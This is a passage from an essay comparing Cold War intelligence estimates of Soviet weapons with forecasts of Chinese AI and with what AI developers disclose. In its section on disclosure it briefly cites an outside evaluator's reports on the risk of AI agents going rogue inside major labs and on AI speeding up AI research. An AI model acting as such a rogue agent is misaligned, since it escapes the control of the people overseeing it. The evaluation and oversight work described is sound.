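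Biopreparat's cover story was mostly true statements about medical research. The best evidence that Soviet authorities also put false accounts into scientific journals comes from Sverdlovsk, where anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in April 1979 and killed at least 66 people. In 1980, articles in Soviet medical and veterinary journals attributed the outbreak to infected meat. Several American scientists found this plausible, since livestock in the region did catch anthrax and people can get it from eating infected animals.

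But two local pathologists had kept tissue samples showing that the victims had inhaled the spores. In 1994 a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory. Both findings depended on people and records in the city that nobody reading the journals in 1980 could reach.

Fear of deception can also do damage. The British bomb report that Beria distrusted was genuine. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist spying for Moscow at Los Alamos, supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet designers still checked all of it themselves because they could not be sure it was reliable. An analyst who treats every convenient document as a plant will be hard to fool but will also discard or delay much accurate information.

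### Ufimtsev's theory and the aircraft it helped to design

By contrast, the Soviet Union published Pyotr Ufimtsev's valuable work without seeing its military use. Ufimtsev, a physicist, studied how radio waves scatter from objects. The usual method treated each point the waves hit as though it lay on an endless flat sheet. This works well in the middle of a panel but badly near an edge, where the electric currents behave differently. Ufimtsev calculated the extra currents at the edges and added their contribution to the total.

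The correction is small when a large flat surface reflects radar straight back to the receiver. It matters much more for an aircraft whose surfaces deflect the main reflection elsewhere, because the edges may then produce much of the remaining signal. Ufimtsev published the theory in Moscow in 1962, and the US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division translated it in 1971. A few years later Denys Overholser, a Lockheed engineer, used it in a computer program that predicted how aircraft reflect radar. Lockheed's work led to a test aircraft that flew in 1977 and then to the F-117, which the Air Force kept secret until 1988.

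Lockheed's engineers certainly found Ufimtsev's theory useful, but they also had methods of their own, so it is debatable how much the first design owed to him.

Ufimtsev's book gave American readers a method of calculation. An analyst who took it as a sign of a secret Soviet stealth aircraft would have been wrong, because the Soviet authorities had let him publish it and Soviet aircraft designers showed little interest. The translators had little reason to expect an American stealth aircraft either. The theory's use became clear only to an engineer who had the right problem and a computer able to do the calculations. An analyst reading a Chinese paper on a new way to train AI models needs the same caution.

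### What AI developers publish and withhold

AI developers used to describe their largest models in some detail. When OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, it gave the model's size, the sources of its training data, and its training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in FLOP). OpenAI withheld all of these from its March 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Google made a similar change between PaLM in 2022 and PaLM 2 in 2023.

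Chinese companies have often disclosed more, and several release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model covered the design, the training method and the chip time used, but described the data only in general terms. In 2025, however, Alibaba did not release the parameters of its largest model, Qwen3-Max.

| Model | Parameters | Training data | Training compute |
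|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens (word fragments), with sources and proportions | About 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion tokens, without a full list of sources | 2.8 million chip-hours |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba, 2025) | More than 1 trillion | 36 trillion tokens, without a full list of sources | Withheld |

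The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a broader measure compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, also suggests that companies are disclosing less. Their average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, with training data and compute among the weakest areas. Part of the fall may come from changes in the companies and questions covered.

Silence about compute from a leading American company is therefore almost no evidence of anything unusual, as in the table's case where commercial secrecy is common. If DeepSeek stopped publishing after years of detailed reports, that would be stronger evidence, though the most likely explanation would still be that it wanted to protect its business.

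No case like the Sverdlovsk articles has become public in AI, but accurate statements that leave readers with the wrong impression are easier to find. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million and said this excluded earlier research and experiments, but many press reports treated the figure as the full cost of developing the model.

Anthropic's account of its own research is a subtler case. In August 2026, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought a true speed-up above two was plausible.

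METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A foreign analyst with only the public sentence could not have told 1.97 from, say, 1.4. The difference mattered for risk as well as forecasting. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but called it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

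Outside evaluators such as METR can see evidence that the public cannot, but companies decide how much of it the evaluators may publish. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on an Anthropic report of February 2026, drew on five passages that the company had cut from the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) dealt with the danger of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

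In November 2026 Anthropic withheld much more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions don't prove that Anthropic had become more secretive in general, because a rival would gain more from learning how to speed up research than from reading about rogue agents. The American physicists of 1940 also held back the results that would have helped a competitor most.

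METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of the assessment are better off than Flerov was, since they know that evidence is missing and roughly what it is. They still have to trust METR about what the missing evidence supports, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

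Two announcements about cryptography show how disclosure can shrink as a result becomes more dangerous. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. Outsiders could check the work, but some claims were harder to check than others. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone can run the code for a full attack and see whether it recovers the keys, while a claim to have made an attack somewhat faster may need experts to examine it, even when it comes with a machine-checked proof.

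In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Outsiders cannot test these models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

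Even so, foreign laboratories learned something useful from the statement. Soviet bomb designers had the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work, and other AI developers now know that a search for these weaknesses can succeed, because two companies' models have done it. The missing dates mainly hinder people trying to measure progress. The companies said only that they had made the discoveries "in recent months", so a forecaster who dates the capability to 5 December will place it too late, by an amount outsiders cannot calculate.

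## Cold War estimates and later forecasts compared with what happened

Early in the Cold War, American intelligence agencies estimated the dates of the first Soviet atomic bomb and satellite, and the size of the Soviet force of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Their date for the bomb was almost four years too late, their year for the satellite was right, and their missile estimates were many times too high. These results had different causes, some of which recur in recent forecasts about Chinese AI.

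### The Soviet atomic bomb

For several years American analysts thought a Soviet atomic bomb was possible as early as mid-1950 but unlikely before mid-1953 (Burr, *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*). The first test took place on 29 August 1949, about ten months before the earlier date and three years and ten months before the later one. The CIA repeated both dates in a memorandum of 20 September, three weeks after the test.

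By then an American aircraft had collected radioactive debris over the North Pacific. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* recounts that the Americans knew of the test within days. President Truman announced it on 23 September. A few weeks later, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter still argued that the test had not surprised the agency.

The analysts had some good evidence about materials. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from a plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was making 500 kilograms of calcium metal a day for shipment to Ukraine. Lowenhaupt's *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* describes this as the lead that the Manhattan Project's foreign intelligence section had been waiting for. The calcium was probably meant for turning uranium compounds into metal, though the engineer believed it would slow neutrons in a reactor. Making the metal takes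 two atoms of calcium for every atom of uranium, so 500 kilograms of calcium yields at most about 1.5 tonnes of uranium. At that rate, about a hundred days of output would have been enough for the first Soviet plutonium reactor, which held roughly 150 tonnes.

That is a useful limit on the supply of one material, but it does not show when a bomb would be ready, because the reactor, the plutonium extraction plant and the weapon design could each have taken longer.

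Knowing that the Soviet Union could make heavy water was less helpful. Plutonium reactors of that period needed either heavy water or very pure graphite as a moderator. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the CIA knew that the Soviet Union could make heavy water on a large scale, but as late as 1951 it did not know that Soviet physicists had chosen graphite.

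The analysts also did not know how much Soviet agents had learned from inside the Manhattan Project. Historians often say that espionage saved the Soviet programme one or two years. If that is right, it explains at most about half the error, so the analysts must also have underestimated what Soviet scientists and industry could do without stolen designs. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how investigators repeatedly condemned the work of the CIA office responsible for such estimates before the agency abolished it in late 1950.

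### Sputnik

The estimates of the first Soviet satellite were much better. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) traces them through the CIA's files. In a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint formal assessment, the American agencies judged in December 1955 that the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. A month later the CIA's scientific office thought late 1956 or early 1957 was possible if Moscow spared no cost. In March 1957 the agencies agreed that a launch was possible that year, and Sputnik went up on 4 October.

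Much of the evidence that the Soviet Union would launch a satellite was public. Soviet scientists had discussed satellites in print for decades, and in 1955 the Soviet government announced that it would launch one during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme from July 1957 to December 1958. In mid-1957 one scientist told the Soviet press that the launch would come within months. Another told a colleague that it would be in September or October, and the CIA reported this on 17 July.

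Other statements wrongly suggested a later launch, so analysts could not simply trust or distrust Soviet statements as a class. In April 1956 Leonid Sedov, whom the CIA took to be the programme's lead scientist, said the satellites might not be ready during the geophysical year. On 30 September 1957, four days before the launch, the CIA circulated a Soviet scientist's remark that the satellite was still being tested.

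The analysts also read too much into some remarks. After Soviet delegates said at a conference that American radar would spot the satellite within minutes, the CIA inferred in an August 1956 report that it would be launched from the Kapustin Yar missile range. It was launched from Tyuratam, a newer range in Kazakhstan. In the same report, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union planned 12 to 14 satellites, but according to Ryan and Keeley the actual programme had four.

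In April 1957 the CIA received signs of launch preparations that would have looked much the same for a missile test as for a satellite. Allen Dulles, the agency's director, wrote to the Pentagon on 5 July that his analysts lacked the evidence to put a probability on a launch date. In the introduction to its released Sputnik files, the CIA says that its analysts reported in June that a launch was imminent, which is firmer than what Dulles told the Pentagon.

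A review the next year noted that the CIA had correctly said the Soviet Union could orbit a satellite in 1957. It added, "Yet we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite." The CIA could have defended the same estimate if Sputnik had not launched until 1958, because an estimate of what a country can do is hard to prove wrong. Another internal review found that the March estimate rested more on educated guesses than on hard facts.

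The decision to launch Sputnik depended on facts that could not be found in Soviet physics literature. Sergei Korolev, the chief rocket designer, was developing a large scientific satellite, but it was late. The American Physical Society's *October, 1957* explains that he had heard of the American satellite plans and chose to launch a small satellite without scientific instruments first. In January 1957 he told his government that the Americans had tried and failed to orbit a satellite the previous September. That launch was actually a test of the Army's Jupiter C missile, which carried a dummy fourth stage full of sand (Siddiqi, 2017, *Sputnik remembered*). This Soviet misreading of an American programme helped set the launch date that American analysts were trying to forecast.

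The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 surprised the press and public, but not President Eisenhower. The CIA had briefed two congressional committees on Soviet missiles eight times in 1956 and 1957. The records of those briefings do not mention the satellite estimate, though the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee said the CIA had kept senior members informed. Eisenhower had heard warnings about the prestige at stake but had chosen a slower American satellite programme, partly to keep it separate from military missiles.

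Eloise Page, who collected scientific intelligence for the CIA, remembered a far more precise warning. She said years later that by May 1957 her unit had a launch window of 20 September to 4 October, and that the head of an interagency committee refused to circulate it because he believed nothing the Soviets said. The earliest such report Ryan and Keeley could find dates from July. Her account of the refusal is plausible, but she may have remembered the window as more precise than it was because she knew the launch date by then.

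### Whether Krieger predicted the date

F. J. Krieger, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute then working mainly for the Air Force, collected Soviet writings on spaceflight and, according to a popular story, used them to predict Sputnik's launch date. *Behind the Sputniks* (Krieger, 1957) surveys Soviet work on satellites, flights to the moon and long-range rockets from the turn of the century up to the launch, so it cannot be the forecast. The book replaced a RAND memorandum from earlier that year.

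The best evidence supports only a weaker version of the story. Time's *Defense Top Hand at Rand*, published about nine years later, credits RAND with warning the Air Force in June 1957 that the satellite would go up around 17 September, but it does not mention Krieger.

That date was also easy to guess, because it was the centenary of the birth of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian pioneer of rocket theory. Dulles considered it in his July letter but gave reasons to doubt it. According to APS, the Soviets originally hoped to launch that day. But nobody could have read a settled date in June. According to The Space Review, a Soviet commission approved the launch only in late August, on condition that the R-7 rocket succeeded a second time, which it did on 7 September. Someone at RAND may well have named the anniversary and missed by 17 days, which would have been a good guess about Soviet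 intentions. Krieger's collection is better evidence that the satellite programme was no secret than that its timetable was public.

### The missile gap

The R-7 was also the first ICBM, so Sputnik made people ask how many the Soviet Union would soon have. Politicians, among them Senator John F. Kennedy, warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The agencies' estimates for about mid-1961 fell sharply as the date approached:

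| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers | How many times too high |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500, at some point between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | 83 to 125 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 by mid-1961 | 23 to 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | 8 to 25 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 2 to 6 |
| Later record | 4, or 6 counting two at the test range | |

The comparison is a little unfair because the first estimate described what Soviet industry could produce if the leadership gave missiles the highest priority. The analysts had again estimated a capability, but this time the leadership did not give it that priority. The R-7 needed an enormous launch pad and hours of fuelling, so the Soviet government built only a handful of sites while it waited for a more practical missile.

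They also had very little evidence about deployment. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. U-2 aircraft had photographed only part of the country when the overflights ended in May 1960, after a Soviet missile shot one down. Finding no missile bases in the photographs was therefore weak evidence that there were none elsewhere. In the June 1961 estimate, the Army and Navy correctly held that there were only a few launchers, while the Air Force thought there were more than 100.

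Between June and September, photographs from CORONA, the first American spy satellite, covered much more of the territory where bases might be, so the absence of missile sites in them became informative. According to Smith's history of CIA technical analysis, CORONA had photographed all 25 Soviet ICBM complexes by September 1964. In 1968 the agencies could confidently write that no new ones had appeared in the past year. This conclusion was much safer than one drawn from the absence of a topic in Soviet journals, because a missile complex of the 1960s could hardly escape repeated photography.

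Later forecasts erred in the opposite direction. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter checked 51 forecasts by American defence secretaries of future Soviet missile and bomber numbers, each given as a range, against the actual numbers. The actual number was above the range 42 times. Many of the forecasts overlapped, so the errors were not independent. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that American agencies always exaggerated the Soviet threat. Analysts could count existing launchers well from satellite photographs, but the photographs could not show whether Soviet leaders had decided to build more.

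### What cameras and telemetry settled, and what they did not

Smith gives several more examples of questions that analysts could not have settled by reading. U-2 photographs showed that an earlier "bomber gap" did not exist. They also showed that the missile-defence research site at Sary Shagan, whose existence analysts already suspected, was about the size of New Jersey.

Estimating the performance of Soviet missiles was a different problem, and telemetry helped most. During a test flight, sensors on the missile radioed their readings to the ground so that Soviet engineers could find out what had failed. American stations recorded the same signals, and analysts had to work out which sensor had produced each of the hundreds of traces. They then built a computer model of the missile and adjusted it until the simulated flight matched the recorded one, which gave them estimates of the missile's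 range, fuel use and payload.

A 1969 internal CIA study found that only 1 per cent of intercepted signals concerned the performance and characteristics of Soviet missiles.

The agencies disagreed more once they had better data. In 1959 they recorded no disagreements in their estimate of Soviet missile and space capabilities. By 1964 they disagreed about both the capabilities and the number of ICBM sites, which Smith attributes mainly to having more data to interpret. Their earlier agreement was not a sign of accuracy, since they soon overestimated the missile force by a factor of at least 23.

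The longest dispute Smith describes concerned the SS-8, an ICBM that Soviet crews began testing in April 1961. Analysts had telemetry, trajectory data and optical measurements, yet in early 1963 the agencies could say only that its warhead weighed either about 3,500 pounds or about 17,500. Khrushchev had boasted of an ICBM that could carry very large bombs, and the SS-8 was the only candidate. Two panels of outside experts favoured the smaller figure that year, but the Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency still would not rule out 10,000 pounds or more. In November 1964 the Soviet army paraded a missile through Moscow. Its size and shape showed that it was the SS-8 and that its warhead weighed between 3,000 and 4,000 pounds.

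Open material also helped analysts study the Soviet space program. According to Richelson's *U.S. Intelligence and the Soviet Space Program* (2015), American photographic analysts used two Soviet documentary films about cosmonauts to study the launch facilities at Tyuratam in 1963. Other analysts worked out the purpose of Soviet satellites partly from the wording of official launch announcements.

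Secret data could also mislead people who would not listen to outsiders. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who commented on Smith's paper, described a dispute over a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Academic seismologists had shown that the rock under the Soviet test site transmitted shock waves differently from the rock in Nevada. He argued that the intelligence agencies rejected this evidence and the Reagan administration then wrongly accused the Soviet Union of blatant violations.

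### Forecasts scored in bulk

Historians write about Pearl Harbor and the missile gap because something went badly wrong, and few people study routine estimates that were correct. If 100 of 1,000 estimates are wrong, and historians examine 60 of the wrong ones and 18 of the correct ones, then 77 per cent of the estimates they study will be wrong, even though the true rate is 10 per cent. Official histories can have the opposite bias. Smith, Ryan and Keeley were all writing for CIA publications, and Smith worked from a partial release of documents.

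A fairer test is to score every forecast from one office. David Mandel and Alan Barnes did this in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), using 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. Because the analysts had given numerical probabilities, the researchers could check discrimination, or whether analysts gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that did not. They could also check calibration, or whether events given a 70 per cent chance happened about 70 per cent of the time.

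The forecasts did well on both. About 94 per cent gave the actual outcome a probability above 50 per cent, and senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. The main fault was underconfidence, which was worse on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy. An office that knows its forecasts are underconfident can correct for this by moving its probabilities further from 50 per cent.

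Forecasts of foreign technology are unlikely to be as successful. Most of the Canadian questions concerned political and military events in the near future, and over short periods things often stay as they are. Forecasting a laboratory's progress over three years leaves much more room for error.

SciCast was a forecasting tournament on science and technology that George Mason University ran from 2013 to 2015, with money from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies. Participants adjusted a shared probability for each question and earned points if the change moved it towards the right answer. They could also link questions, so that news about one result automatically changed the probability of another.

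The organisers could score such forecasts with the Brier score, which in its simplest form squares the difference between the probability and the outcome. A 90 per cent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, so lower scores are better. The Brier score cannot be applied to the CIA's 1949 dates, because the analysts gave neither date a probability. Anyone could check the answers to SciCast's questions, but most questions had to resolve within the life of the project, so SciCast tested forecasts over months better than the multi-year forecasts that defence planners want.

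Forecasts about AI have had larger errors. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on four tests a year ahead. They expected the best model to score 12.7 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, and it scored 50.3. They underestimated progress on a general knowledge test by about ten points, but slightly overestimated progress on making image recognition robust to tampering. The forecasters did not have to contend with foreign secrecy, which suggests that better access to Chinese laboratories would remove only part of the uncertainty about Chinese AI.

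### Forecasts of the American lead in AI

Few people who discuss the American lead in AI give a date and a measure that others can check. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did in November 2017, predicting that China would catch up by 2020 and be better than the United States by 2025. In June 2023 Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind. In May 2024 Schmidt put the American lead at two or three years.

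| Forecast or estimate | What followed | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, 2017: China level by 2020 | The best American models still led at the end of 2025 | At least five years too early |
| Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023: at least two or three years behind | Chinese models roughly matched the March 2023 version of GPT-4 by mid-2024 | Lag at least nine months too long |
| Schmidt, 2024: two or three years behind | DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o after seven months | Lag 17 to 29 months too long |

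These scores are rough because they depend on the tests used to compare the models. They also treat "two years behind" as a forecast of how long catching up would take, but the phrase can also mean that China's best model today is as good as America's best model of two years ago. If the follower is moving faster, it may need only seven months to make the progress that took the leader two years. A reader who mistakes the second meaning for a forecast will then expect catching up to take far longer than it would.

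Schmidt's two errors were in opposite directions. In 2017 he was too impressed by China's plans and number of engineers, and in 2024 he seems to have overestimated the effect of American restrictions on chip exports. He revised his view before most investors did, saying on American television in December 2024 that China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months.

### What was public before DeepSeek and Kimi K3

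On 27 January 2025 the chip company Nvidia lost 17 per cent of its value, nearly $600 billion, as investors reacted to DeepSeek's R1. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek had released it a week earlier, and most of what made it possible was already public before then.

In February 2024 DeepSeek had published the training method it later used for R1. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average, which removes the need for a second large model to judge them. In May 2024 the company released V2, whose low price started a price war among Chinese AI companies. On 20 November it put a preview of R1 online, reported scores close to those of OpenAI's first reasoning model on some mathematics tests, and said that an open version was coming soon. The V3 report, which gave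 the training cost that caused much of the alarm, came out on 26 December, 32 days before the shares fell.

A specialist reader therefore had better warning than the CIA had of Sputnik. The company had announced the product and let people try it, but had given no release date. Investors may have been reacting less to the model than to what it implied about demand for chips, and the papers did not settle that question. It is harder to know whether governments were surprised, because their estimates from 2024 are still secret.

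Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, came as another surprise in July 2026. Moonshot had published a report on its own reasoning model on the same day as R1, but the report got far less attention. In July 2025 it released Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, and described how it had kept such a large training run stable. In October it published a more efficient way for models to handle long texts, and in November it released a version of K2 that could reason through hundreds of steps while using software tools. An upgrade, K2.5, followed in January 2026. Someone who had read all this could reasonably have thought another strong Moonshot model very likely within the year, but would have had to guess the month and how close it would come to the best American models.

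## Mirror-imaging in the analysis of foreign programmes

An analyst who says that Chinese AI is seven months or two years behind American AI has to assume that developers in both countries are trying to build the same thing in much the same way. That may well be true, but an analyst who takes it for granted is mirror-imaging.

Mirror-imaging takes at least three forms. An analyst can assume that a rival has the same goal, as Sergei Korolev probably did when he mistook an American missile test for a failed satellite launch. An analyst can assume that a rival has taken the same technical route, as Soran and Stillman did when they based their model of the Kyshtym plant on Hanford. An analyst can also assume that a rival faces the same constraints, and conclude that it would rule out whatever would be too expensive or dangerous at home.

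Analysts who assume that a foreign programme resembles their own are sometimes correct. The first Soviet atomic bomb did resemble the American plutonium bomb, because Soviet designers had copied it. The assumption becomes a mistake when analysts substitute it for evidence or discard evidence because of it.

### The Alfa submarine

In 1969 people walking beside the Neva in Leningrad saw a small, streamlined submarine at the Sudomekh shipyard. American analysts first took it for a new diesel boat because the yard's last submarines had been diesels. Herb Lord, an experienced photo interpreter, concluded that it was nuclear-powered. At about 79 metres long, it was the smallest nuclear attack submarine in the world. NATO called it the Alfa. The main account of what followed is *Unravelling a Cold War Mystery* (Thamm, 1993), a once-classified article by the naval intelligence analyst who took over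 the case from Lord.

Photographs of the yard showed a "highly reflective" piece of hull near the assembly shed, although most steels turn almost black outdoors. Lord ruled out stainless steel, aluminium and glass fibre, and concluded that the hull was a titanium alloy. Titanium is stronger than steel, a third lighter and non-magnetic, so a titanium submarine might dive deeper and be harder to detect. Similar bright sections later appeared at Severodvinsk, a northern yard linked to Leningrad by inland waterway. Lord searched years of reports and found altered assembly halls, unusual railway cars and rising production of titanium sponge, the raw form of the metal. Each had other possible explanations, but titanium submarines would explain them all.

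Thamm's account barely mentions Soviet technical literature. A 1971 CIA study concluded that Soviet researchers had learned to shape and weld thick titanium plate after years of work, but Thamm does not say whether the study drew on Soviet papers. The only use of published science he describes was by a sceptic. At a CIA-sponsored meeting in 1978, an expert presented several dozen formulae from open sources and argued that they proved titanium alloys dissolve in sea water, when in fact titanium resists it very well.

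The sceptics' best argument was about welding. Hot titanium reacts with air, so welders have to shield it, usually with argon. American experts accepted that Soviet workers could weld small aircraft and missile parts in sealed chambers, but not huge hull sections in a dirty shipyard. Thamm calls this a reasonable view, and later reports partly supported it. Nearly all of them mentioned trouble with the welding, and the first boat took seven or eight years to build instead of the usual one or two. The sceptics were right that the job was extremely difficult, but they wrongly assumed that the Soviet navy would give up where the American navy would have.

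Other objections came from American practice. The engineers around Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US nuclear navy, trusted reactors cooled by pressurised water and crews who worked the controls by hand. Informants reported that the Alfa had a crew of 15, or of between 18 and 45. Rickover's team thought that nobody could run a nuclear submarine with so few people and that it would be irresponsible to automate so much, so analysts shelved the reports for a time. The Alfa did have a small crew, extensive automation and a reactor cooled by liquid metal. The American worry about safety was sound, since coolant spilled from the first boat's reactor during sea trials and wrecked it, but the Soviet navy kept building the class.

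But the sceptics also had a theory of how the Soviet Union differed from the United States. For years they had watched Soviet yards make small improvements to old designs and keep double hulls long after the advantages of single ones were known. They believed that Soviet builders never put the newest technology into series production, because Soviet society punished failure and no designer would risk a career on it. This fitted the submarines they had seen before, but not the Alfa. The sceptics thus assumed that Soviet shipyards had similar abilities to American ones but that Soviet designers were more cautious, and both assumptions made a titanium hull seem unlikely. Reminding them that foreigners think differently would only have strengthened their belief in Soviet caution.

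Lord argued his case for about eight years and retired without convincing the Navy. Thamm took over in 1978. CIA staff helped screen several thousand reports for mentions of titanium, and the agency convened a second panel of outside experts, most of whom still doubted that Soviet yards could build titanium hulls in series. This time Naval Intelligence overruled the experts. Its director had Thamm brief the Vice Chief of Naval Operations, who accepted the assessment and wanted the Navy to have it as soon as possible.

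In March 1979 American sensors tracked an Alfa at more than 40 knots underwater. The Navy seems to have accepted the main point before then, because in January one of its commanders had credited the intelligence with saving $325 million on new torpedo designs. Speed is in any case better evidence about a submarine's engine and shape than about its metal. The size of the crew remained uncertain for longer. In 1981 an informant saw a rescue sphere being lowered into an Alfa and estimated its diameter, and an engineer calculated from that estimate that the sphere would hold 37 to 39 men.

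Thamm was on the winning side and wrote for colleagues, so his account is probably more favourable to the analysts who believed in the titanium hull than a sceptic's would be. He credits the Alfa with diving deeper than any other submarine. Later published figures put its working depth at roughly 350 to 400 metres, about the same as some American boats of the time, so analysts who were right about the titanium had inferred too much from it. Stubborn minorities can also be wrong, as the Air Force was when it insisted that the SS-8 carried a heavy warhead.

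### Trials of a remedy

Intelligence agencies have tried to correct this sort of reasoning with structured methods. One of the best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), devised by the CIA analyst Richards Heuer. The user writes the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then rates how well each item fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). Only the negative ratings count towards the total, so the explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first. This scoring is meant to stop people from just collecting support for the explanation they favour.

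The ACH scoring rule can rank an explanation first even when most of the evidence favours its rival. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example in which one explanation has four ratings of +2 and one of −2, while a second has three zeros, a +1 and a −1. ACH counts only the negative ratings, so it ranks the second explanation first, with a score of −1 against −2.

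The same researchers tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly assigned half to learn and use it, and let the rest work as they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew the size of each tribe and how common 12 traits were in it, so the researchers could calculate the right probabilities. Dhami, Belton and Mandel then examined the same analysts' written workings in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (2019).

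| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100 per cent) | 177 per cent | 154 per cent |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Took the tribes' sizes into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Correlation between the rated and actual usefulness of evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |

ACH did not reduce error. The group that used it had a slightly higher average error, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Random guesses would have been off by 33 points. ACH users were much better at telling which evidence was useful, but their answers were no more accurate. A defender of the method could fairly object that only five of the 25 followed its central rule of relying on contrary evidence alone. The trial therefore tested how well ACH works as trained analysts use it, which is probably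 what an agency most needs to know.

A larger trial used vaguer evidence, closer to what analysts normally see. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti was the work of gangs or street artists, using background checks and informants of varying reliability. The task had no correct answer, so the researchers measured only whether people's judgements were consistent with one another and with their own reading of the evidence. ACH users showed no advantage. In a 24-person experiment that Dhami and colleagues review, ACH reduced bias among novices but not among experienced analysts.

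Simple arithmetic helped more. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each British analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, the average error fell by 35 per cent. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 per cent, and averaging groups of two or three gave much of the benefit. However, averaging random numbers reduced error by a similar amount, so most of the gain from averaging came from cancelling out noise. Training can also help. Karvetski and Mandel cite an earlier study in which only 53 per cent of analysts consistently chose the option they had rated more likely. After brief training in updating probabilities from evidence, 83 per cent did.

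None of these experiments tested mirror-imaging. The British analysts received a complete list of explanations and the exact probability of each trait, which are the inputs that mirror-imaging distorts. The Alfa sceptics would have entered the welding problem in an ACH table as strong evidence against titanium, and because ACH counts only contrary evidence, the table would have supported their conclusion. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but most of the experts on both Alfa panels made the same error. It would probably have helped more to ask them separately whether the welding was physically impossible or just more trouble than the US Navy would accept.

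### China's aims and routes in AI

William Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China, accuses American observers of something very close to mirror-imaging. He and his colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argue that Americans focus on large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, and overlook other Chinese routes to general AI, meaning systems that can match people at most kinds of mental task. These routes include brain-inspired AI, which imitates the structure or workings of the brain, and embodied AI, which learns by acting on its surroundings, usually in a robot. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) call it "dangerously misleading" to assume that both countries are competing in the same arena.

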